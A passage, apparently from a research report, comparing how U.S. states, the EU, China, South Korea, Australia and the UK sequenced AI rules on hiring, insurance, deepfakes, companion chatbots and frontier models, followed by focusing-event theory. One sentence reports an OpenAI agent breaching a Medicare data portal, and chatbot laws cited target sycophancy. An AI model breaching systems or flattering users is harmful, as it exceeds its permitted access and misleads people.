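Some of the hiring rules are narrow. Illinois's 2019 law requires employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse a video interview. *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), a catalogue by the law firm Taft, describes a later addition to that law, under which employers that rely only on AI to choose who gets an in-person interview must report demographic data to the state. Maryland's 2020 rule covers only face recognition during interviews. New Jersey has acted by regulation rather than statute.

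Insurance regulation began with a broad rule and moved to simpler ones. Colorado's 2021 law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits, so insurers have to examine their models to know whether they comply. Later laws on health claims mostly require that a person make the decision. In Georgia, for example, reviewers may not base a coverage decision solely on AI, and a clinician must take part before a patient gets a denial. By August 2025, according to Taft, insurance regulators in 23 states and the District of Columbia had also adopted a model bulletin on AI, which is only guidance.

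States disagree more about therapy chatbots than about claims. Utah allows them if companies tell users they are talking to a machine, limit advertising, and do not sell users' health data. Nevada bans the use of AI to diagnose or treat mental illness. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from using AI to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. Rhode Island passed a similar law in 2026, and *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup lobby group Engine, lists Colorado and Maine as having similar laws.

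### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes became a public problem in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Virginia already had a 2014 law against maliciously sharing sexual pictures of someone without consent. In March 2019 it extended the law to pictures created or altered to depict a recognisable real person. This small amendment kept the old conditions, so prosecutors still had to show that the person who shared the picture meant to coerce, harass or intimidate. That may leave out someone who posted it for amusement.

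California instead gave victims a right to sue in October 2019. Victims who sue don't have to persuade a prosecutor, but they must find the person responsible and pay a lawyer. New York created a right to sue in 2020 and made sharing adult deepfakes a crime in 2023. Its May 2025 budget made it a crime to use a minor's image or likeness to generate sexual content with AI, according to WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025).

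Since 1996, the federal definition of child pornography has included pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. Congress wrote that definition with photo-editing software in mind, but it also fits modern deepfakes. The state laws of the 2020s mainly filled gaps in federal coverage of adults and wholly invented children.

By May 2025 more than half the states regulated some deepfakes, especially sexual ones, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). In Congress, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House didn't vote before the session ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May.

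The act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which began in May 2026 after platforms had a year to prepare.

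The federal act leaves two gaps that matter for later state laws. Victims cannot sue under it, as Brookings points out, though it leaves in place state laws that let them sue. It also punishes publishing images but not making them, so it does little about apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes. In October 2025, California's AB 621 extended liability to businesses that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after being notified. Engine expects other states to go further and cover payment processors, cloud hosts and the AI tools themselves. In six years the rules moved from the individuals who share pictures to the platforms that host them, and they are now moving to the companies that supply the tools and services.

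### Companion chatbots

California had a law on bots before companion chatbots were popular. Since 2019 it has been illegal there to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law targets brief deception by a salesman or campaigner and does not address people who know a chatbot is a machine and talk to it for hours every day.

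New York passed the first law aimed at relationships with AI companions as part of its budget in May 2025. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. These duties cover users of every age. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the law took effect on 5 November 2025 and that the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The same budget bill brought a second domain into the table by requiring sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a shopper's personal data to set a price.

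California's governor signed the first law with duties toward minors on 13 October 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition can cover products that aren't marketed as companions. For all users, the operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

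The weak point of SB 243 was that most of its duties toward children applied only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor, so an operator that never asked a user's age had few such duties. Hours after signing the law, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

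Other states mostly followed the New York and California pattern in the first half of 2026, with disclosure for everyone, a crisis protocol and extra duties toward minors. Washington and Oregon did so, while Colorado added a duty to estimate users' ages and Georgia also covered chatbots built into other platforms. Hawaii was the latest state to join them as of July, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

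California and New York then each passed a second law that regulates how a chatbot behaves. California's Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and its Assembly by 64 to 4, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. Both chambers of New York's legislature passed a ban on unsafe features in the first week of June, and the governor signed it in late October.

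California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) repeals the rules in SB 243 that depended on knowing a user's age. An operator must now determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. Chatbot apps will usually get the age from the phone's operating system, which another California law requires to share the user's age bracket. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators of chatbots on websites will have to follow regulations that the attorney general has proposed, and a user's own statement of age will not be enough.

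An operator that admits children must set several defaults that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot may not send push notifications or carry memories between conversations, with some leeway on memory for users 16 and over, and it must limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. The operator must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and undergo independent audits. It must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, and giving praise "disproportionate to the context". Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm.

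New York's law lists twelve "unsafe" features and has no time limits or audits; New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains the full text. Some features resemble California's, but the wording is often stricter. California requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, whereas New York prohibits outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy". A chatbot may not present outputs as its personal opinions. It also may not ask unprompted questions about a minor's feelings, or use anything personal that the minor told it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. In addition to damages, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of any algorithm trained on unlawfully obtained data, but families cannot sue under this law.

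The New York law is meant to ban certain conduct toward children, as press reports say, but its text also affects adults. An operator may offer the listed features only to users it has confirmed, by an approved method, are not minors. Until it checks a 40-year-old's age, it may not offer that person a chatbot that claims to have feelings. The law also covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service and workplace tools. It therefore seems to cover general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT.

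It is hard to say which law is stricter. California's has more requirements, and companies will spend more on complying with it. New York's prohibitions cover more of what a chatbot can say, but they are vague, so they may be either very strict or nearly unenforceable. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks these bills, told Levy that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The attorney general's regulations and the first cases will have to settle that. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most of California's on 1 July 2027, so at the start of December 2026 the older and milder laws of 2025 still applied in both states.

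Toys face a stricter rule. A bill signed with Adam's Law imposes a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws usually identify it by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The threshold measures size rather than danger, but a regulator can check it before anyone has used the model.

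California's legislature passed the first bill on such models, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models above that threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor each year. The bill's most important provision would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued over violations.

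The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that safety standards were needed but objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when a small model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. He appointed a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 put more weight on transparency.

Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which applies to developers of models above the same computing threshold. Firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty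 is $1 million per violation.

Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer can comply by accurately describing a weak safety plan and following it. Challenging such a plan is left to public criticism or a lawsuit after an accident, whereas the vetoed bill would have given that job to the attorney general.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through the same change in one step. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor asked for it to be scaled back after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would make her changes the following year, which is why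 accounts differ on whether she signed the original bill or an amended one. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and finds the amended version much closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, requires a published safety framework and incident reports, as the California and New York laws do. It also requires independent audits from 2028, a part of SB 1047 that neither California nor New York had kept for these models. California moved toward outside checks in September 2026, when its governor signed laws that create a registry of AI auditors and require the auditors to be financially independent of the companies they audit, as reported in Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026). Connecticut's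 2026 law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks but doesn't require a safety framework, so it is only marginally part of this domain.

The count of three states, compared with twelve for chatbots, understates the reach of these laws. Only a handful of companies train models this large, and several of the biggest are based in California, so one state's law reaches most of them. Further states add little unless they require something new, as Illinois did. A similar draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would require frameworks, incident reports and audits nationally.

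### How many bills, and who is counting

Chatbots were a minor subject for state legislators in 2025. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), the Future of Privacy Forum's survey for that year, found 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. About eight of them, or 3.8 per cent, concerned chatbots, compared with 9.6 per cent for hiring and employment and 11.7 per cent for high-risk systems. A year later, Engine counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, of which at least a dozen had become law, more than in any other category.

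The number of chatbot bills grew about tenfold from 2025 to 2026. These figures come from two organisations that sort bills differently. The 2025 survey put each bill under its main subject, so it would have counted a health bill with a section on chatbots as health. But the rise is real, because the Forum's own 2026 tracker had reached a similar total by August.

Totals for all AI legislation vary much more. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) gives a mid-2025 count based on data from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and their staff, published its own count in July 2025. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (Goodwin, 2026) cites a third count, from Stanford University.

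| Source | Period | What it counted | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and colleagues | 2025, to 27 June | AI measures in the Brookings data | 260 | 22 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | 2025, to July | AI measures, including resolutions | Measures in all 50 states | About 100, in 38 states |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | Bills affecting private companies | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting a governor |
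| Stanford, cited by Goodwin | All of 2025 | AI-related bills | Not stated | 150 |
| Engine | 2026, to about June | AI-related bills | More than 1,500 | At least 12 on chatbots alone |

Dawson and colleagues found 53 bills on sexual images in 2025, more than on any other subject, but none that a governor had signed. Taken at face value, this would mean that lawmakers proposed the most bills on sexual deepfakes and enacted the fewest, which is the opposite of what the table shows.

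Part of the answer is that Dawson and colleagues counted only new laws from the 2025 session. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, keeps a running tally of states that have a law on sexual deepfakes, whatever year it passed. A state that legislated in 2023 appears in that tally but not among the enactments of 2025, however strict its law is. By Public Citizen's tally, sexual deepfakes were already well covered when Dawson and colleagues made their count.

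But zero was also wrong for 2025 itself. New Jersey's governor signed a law in April that made it a crime to produce or share deceptive deepfakes for unlawful purposes, including sexual ones, and New York's budget in May contained the crime concerning minors. Both came before the cut-off of 27 June. A search for AI bills introduced in 2025 could easily have missed them, because New York's provision sat inside a long budget bill and New Jersey's bill dated from 2024. This explanation is a guess, though Dawson and colleagues do say in a footnote that trackers use different criteria and that their counts may vary. The survey by Gluck and colleagues would not correct the error, because it leaves out changes to criminal law, where most sexual-deepfake rules are.

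For the order of regulation, a tracker can only be a guide to which statutes to read. Secondary accounts also get details wrong that matter for deciding who was first. Engine credits Oregon with the first chatbot law that lets individuals sue, but California's SB 243 did so in 2025. Engine also described Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier law, but Goodwin found in mid-June that the bill was still waiting for the governor's signature. Taft listed it among the state's laws in August, so the governor probably signed it in between. GovBuddy's summary of SB 1119 says that the law requires an annual risk assessment, but the statute printed below the summary ties the assessment to the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot.

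According to Engine, Tennessee enacted a law in 2026, SB 1493, that makes it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class short of first-degree murder, to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support or simulate human conversation. If that is correct, it would change the picture of chatbot law. Taft does not list the law, but it also omits the Washington and Oregon chatbot laws, so the omission is weak evidence against Engine's claim. Legislatures often pass a much milder version of a bill than the one reported in the news, so the enrolled text is needed to confirm what Tennessee made a crime.

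## Which AI uses Europe, China and other countries regulated first

American rules on AI came mostly from state legislatures that took up one use at a time. The European Union (EU) has a single AI law for its 27 member states, and a national internet regulator writes most of China's rules. If the EU and China regulated the same uses first, the order in the United States probably doesn't depend on American politics.

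### Automated decisions, 1978 to 2023

In January 1978 France passed a data protection law that limited the use of computers in decisions about people. According to the bill's text in the records of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, no court could base a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined their profile or personality. Public offices and private bodies, such as employers and banks, could use a computer profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

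In 1974 the press revealed a French government plan called SAFARI to link the state's files on each citizen through one identifying number. The scandal helped to pass the law's clause on automated decisions, which addressed a different problem. An unrelated scandal had also helped to pass a clause of the American drug law of 1962. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, found that the French legislators were thinking of the future when they wrote the clause on automated decisions. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that officials would hide behind the computer.

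The American standard for credit scoring, in Regulation B, had taken effect ten months before the French law, which limited how far anyone could rely on a scoring system. Regulation B specified how sound such a system had to be.

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found anything like the French clause in less than a handful of other countries before 1995, when an EU directive obliged every member state to adopt a version. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and rests "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. A state could meet this obligation by letting people object, so a bank could keep deciding by computer until a customer complained. Bygrave argued that the rule still applies when a clerk signs off the computer's result without assessing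 it. But an employer or bank could avoid the rule by having someone assess each result.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced this provision in May 2018. It allows fully automated decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A survey of cases by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2022) found that authorities had hardly enforced the older rule and that cases increased only after the GDPR. In December 2023, in its first ruling on credit scores under Article 22, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

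Europe regulated automated hiring decisions in 1995, 24 years before Illinois, but the rule had little effect for more than two decades.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates.

The bans in the EU's AI Act came first, on 2 February 2025. They cover AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, "social scoring" of citizens, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and most emotion recognition at work or school. The police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes. Bans are quick to apply because a company can stop selling a product without waiting for technical standards.

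The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect about two months before California's governor signed SB 53, though the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026.

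High-risk systems were the core of the 2021 proposal, and their rules were to apply from August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the act's list of uses that count as high-risk, in eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification of people; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas and electricity supply |
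| Education | Admissions, grading, detection of cheating |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, promotion, dismissal, monitoring |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessment of travellers, asylum and visa applications |
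| Justice and elections | Help for judges in applying the law; influence on how people vote |

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, drafted mostly before ChatGPT, is an official guess at which uses of AI matter most. Nearly all of its 25 uses involve an institution judging a person who has little choice about it, and nine concern the police or border authorities. Hiring, which American states have been slow to regulate, has its own heading. The list omits sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots.

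Providers of listed systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and allow effective human oversight. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes exceptions for tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. These exceptions never apply to tools that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants would usually remain high-risk.

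The EU had not finished preparing these rules by 2026. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write official technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the rest are still being written. Several member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

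In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that members approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028.

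The delay will last longer for some systems. A provider that has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool after December 2027 without complying.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies, and the omnibus keeps most of the requirements but delays them by sixteen months. Someone who wants strict rules could also object to the delay, since applicants rejected by software get no new protection until then.

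The omnibus also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people on a large scale in January 2026. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools made for that purpose, as well as general image generators if users can predictably get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The part on adults excludes cartoons and edits that don't make an existing picture more revealing. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

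The EU ban applies to the companies that make the apps, unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. A 2024 EU directive already requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes of someone without consent.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and its ban on sexual deepfake tools already apply, although neither was in the 2021 proposal. The rules on hiring, credit and schooling, which were central to that proposal, do not apply yet.

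The AI Act has no special rules for companion chatbots, but a European regulator acted on them before any American state did. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check users' ages. The authority later fined the company five million euros. It relied on its existing powers under the GDPR.

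### China

China first regulated AI that affects what the public reads and watches. In late 2019 regulators required online video and audio services to label deepfakes and banned the use of deepfakes to spread false news. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which already supervised internet content, then led work on a series of rules for different kinds of AI.

The first of China's rules, in March 2022, covered the algorithms that recommend videos, rank search results and dispatch delivery drivers. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the country's AI rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. Companies whose algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and offer a mode for minors, and they must not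 charge some customers unreasonably different prices because of their habits. New York's rule on personalised prices came three years later and only requires disclosure.

China's rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made text, voices, images and video) took effect in January 2023. They require labels on content that could mislead people, and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edits. Rules on generative AI services followed in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's launch. Output must reflect "core socialist values", and services that can shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment. Companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden labels in the files.

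The exemption suggests that regulators worried mainly about AI offered to the public. A Chinese bank can use generative AI internally with few new duties, while a small public chatbot may need official clearance before launch. China's 2021 personal information law does let people refuse a significant decision made about them only by computer, but China has nothing like San Francisco's ban on police face recognition.

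China's regulators published draft rules on companion services in December 2025, after New York and California had passed their first laws on them. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under its influence. It presents the case as an example of the danger, so the case may not have prompted the draft.

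Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Companies may not offer virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent before offering other human-like companions to children under 14, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

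A *People's Daily* commentary in Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* complained that companies' existing youth modes rarely checked users' identities, so teenagers easily got around them. California's first chatbot law had a similar weakness, which Adam's Law, five months later, was meant to fix.

Some Chinese scholars see a deep difference between China and the United States. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with the 2025 laws of New York and California. It found that American law left adults to decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervened only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas the Chinese draft treated users as vulnerable and tried to build social values into the product. Its account of American law is fair for the 2025 laws but fits the two states' 2026 laws badly, since they go well beyond extreme cases.

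### South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom

South Korea made it a crime in 2020 to produce or distribute sexual deepfakes. In 2024, after the faces of students and teachers appeared in such images on Telegram, it extended the crime to possessing or viewing them. In December 2023 it banned deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, in time for the April 2024 general election. The country's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect only on 22 January 2026. It sets requirements for "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, loans and health care, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

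In 2017, before the word "deepfake" existed, the Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including altered ones. A federal crime covering deepfakes followed in 2024. The national online safety regulator has since registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. The government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped the plan in December 2025. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that by November 2026 the government was again planning tighter rules, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal that June.

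The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It regulated vehicles first, in a 2018 act that makes insurers pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in England and Wales, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create them. The 2025 act also relaxed the rule on automated decisions that Britain inherited from the EU. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, new Articles 22A to 22D replace Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. They let organisations make most decisions entirely by computer if they offer safeguards such as human review.

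### What recurs and what differs

The table gives the year in which each jurisdiction adopted its first binding rule.

| Use | United States | European Union | China | South Korea | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about individuals | 1977 (credit scoring) | 1978 (France) | 2021 | 2023 | 1998 | 2024 (disclosure only) |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2019 (Virginia) | 2024 | 2019 (labels on all deepfakes) | 2020 | 2023 (England and Wales) | 2017 (New South Wales) |
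| General-purpose or frontier models | 2025 (California) | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | None | None |
| Companion chatbots | 2025 (New York) | None (Italian order, 2023) | 2026 | None | None | 2025 |

All six jurisdictions in the table passed laws covering sexual deepfakes within about seven years of the first ones, and most used criminal law. No other use of AI has been regulated as consistently. Companion chatbots come next, with new rules in three of the six jurisdictions in 2025 or 2026, all focused largely on children.

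Rules on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and credit are older than rules on sexual deepfakes, but governments have been much more willing to weaken or postpone them. The EU and the United Kingdom did so in the same statutes that tightened their deepfake rules. In the United States, Colorado replaced its act on high-risk systems before the act took effect.

French legislators were first concerned with the power of institutions over individuals, and the EU kept that concern in Annex III of its AI Act. Chinese regulators began with services that could influence public opinion, and they restricted companies much more than the state. American states began with particular products, often to protect a particular kind of victim.

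Governments borrow from one another, so these six records are not independent tests. The 1995 directive required the rest of the EU to adopt the French idea, and South Korea's category of high-impact AI resembles the EU's high-risk list. Borrowing explains the early laws on sexual deepfakes less well, because New South Wales, Virginia and South Korea each extended laws against sexual abuse to altered images between 2017 and 2020, when there were few foreign examples to copy.

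## The view that accidents and visible victims decide the order

On this view, lawmakers act first on harms that have an identifiable victim and a known date. A state legislator could take up hundreds of problems in a session but has time for only a few, and a death with a known cause moves a problem up the list. It gives reporters a story and a committee a witness, and anyone who votes against the bill has to explain that vote to a parent. A gap between two rejection rates does none of these things. Defenders of the view need only claim that uses of AI with recognisable victims are regulated before uses without them. They can accept that disasters aren't the origin of the laws, since bills were already pending before most of the steamboat, aviation and drug disasters.

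Hiring software seems to support this. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose software employers use to screen applicants, alleging that it had helped reject more than a hundred of Mobley's job applications because of race, age and disability. Mobley is an identifiable person, but the alleged harm didn't happen on any one day, and the only way to show it is with statistics about many other applicants.

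### Why an oil spill changed more than a reactor accident

Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, widely reported and fairly rare, and that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm must fall on one place or group, and the public must learn of the event at the same time as officials do. This last condition is important because groups that profit from the existing rules usually know about a problem first and can keep it quiet, and they lose that advantage when everyone finds out at once. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda, and that organised groups then tried either to widen the issue or to contain it.

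The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. The two chambers of Congress had disagreed about a national law on oil-spill liability since 1975. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) concluded that outrage over the visible damage ended this deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes whoever spills oil pay for the cleanup and the damage, became law within seventeen months of the spill.

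Ten years earlier, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, but little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time. Birkland found that this accident had less concrete results, partly because its effects were intangible, with nothing to photograph like a seabird covered in oil. Politicians were also already divided over nuclear power. Hardly anyone defends oil spills, but both sides of the nuclear debate could use the accident. Opponents could say that a reactor had melted, and supporters could say that the safety systems had held.

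"Less concrete" is a fair description if one counts only acts of Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed reactors, tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning after the accident, and the industry set up its own inspection body the same year. A regulator that already has the power to respond can do so without a new statute, so a history that counts only statutes will understate the accident's effect.

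Lawmakers can also draw the wrong lesson from an event. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that little about the September 11 attacks suggested American emergency management had failed. Congress nevertheless moved the federal disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism crowded out floods and hurricanes. The new arrangement coped badly with Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

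The boldest version of the view for AI comes from the British think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules nearly impossible at present, but that a crisis could make them possible. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which led to international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. They find that the response works best where expert institutions already exist, and they don't claim that crises reliably produce good rules. Apart from COVID-19, where the response was disjointed, most of their examples are crises that led to new rules, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to none.

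### Three attempts to test the mechanism

Matthew Kahn, an economist, published a better test in 2007, using votes in the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002 on 380 environmental bills. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked these bills as important and identified the pro-environment vote on each. Fifteen of the bills concerned problems exposed by one of five events: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the discovery of chemical waste buried beneath a neighbourhood at Love Canal in New York State.

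Because many of the same people voted year after year, Kahn could compare each representative with that person's own record. In simplified form, the model was:

chance of a green vote = representative's usual level + level for that year + B × (1 if the bill followed a disaster, otherwise 0) + adjustment for ideology

Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to vote green on the disaster bills than on other environmental bills in the same year, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters shocked politicians into voting for stricter rules. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8 per cent.

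Kahn attributes the effect to changes in the bills themselves. Sponsors of disaster bills had voted green 72.7 per cent of the time over the whole period, against 56.9 per cent for other sponsors, and they probably used the disasters to propose more ambitious bills. When Kahn controlled for the sponsor's record, the effect shrank to less than one point and was no longer statistically significant. Support also varied widely by disaster, rising by 15.1 points for bills that followed Love Canal and falling by 27 for those that followed Chernobyl. Representatives who took no corporate donations were 5.7 points more likely to vote green after a disaster, and each extra ten points in the corporate share of a member's donations lowered the likelihood by 7.5 points.

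This seriously weakens the idea that disasters change minds, but it matters much less for Birkland's claim that disasters bring bills to a vote, because Kahn studied bills that had already reached one. Kahn's figures fit Birkland's claim. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in the hearings of the 1979–80 Congress and three times in those of 1987–88. The League also generally leaves near-unanimous votes off its list, and the House passed its main oil-spill bill by 375 to 5. The study may therefore miss the votes on which a disaster had its fullest effect.

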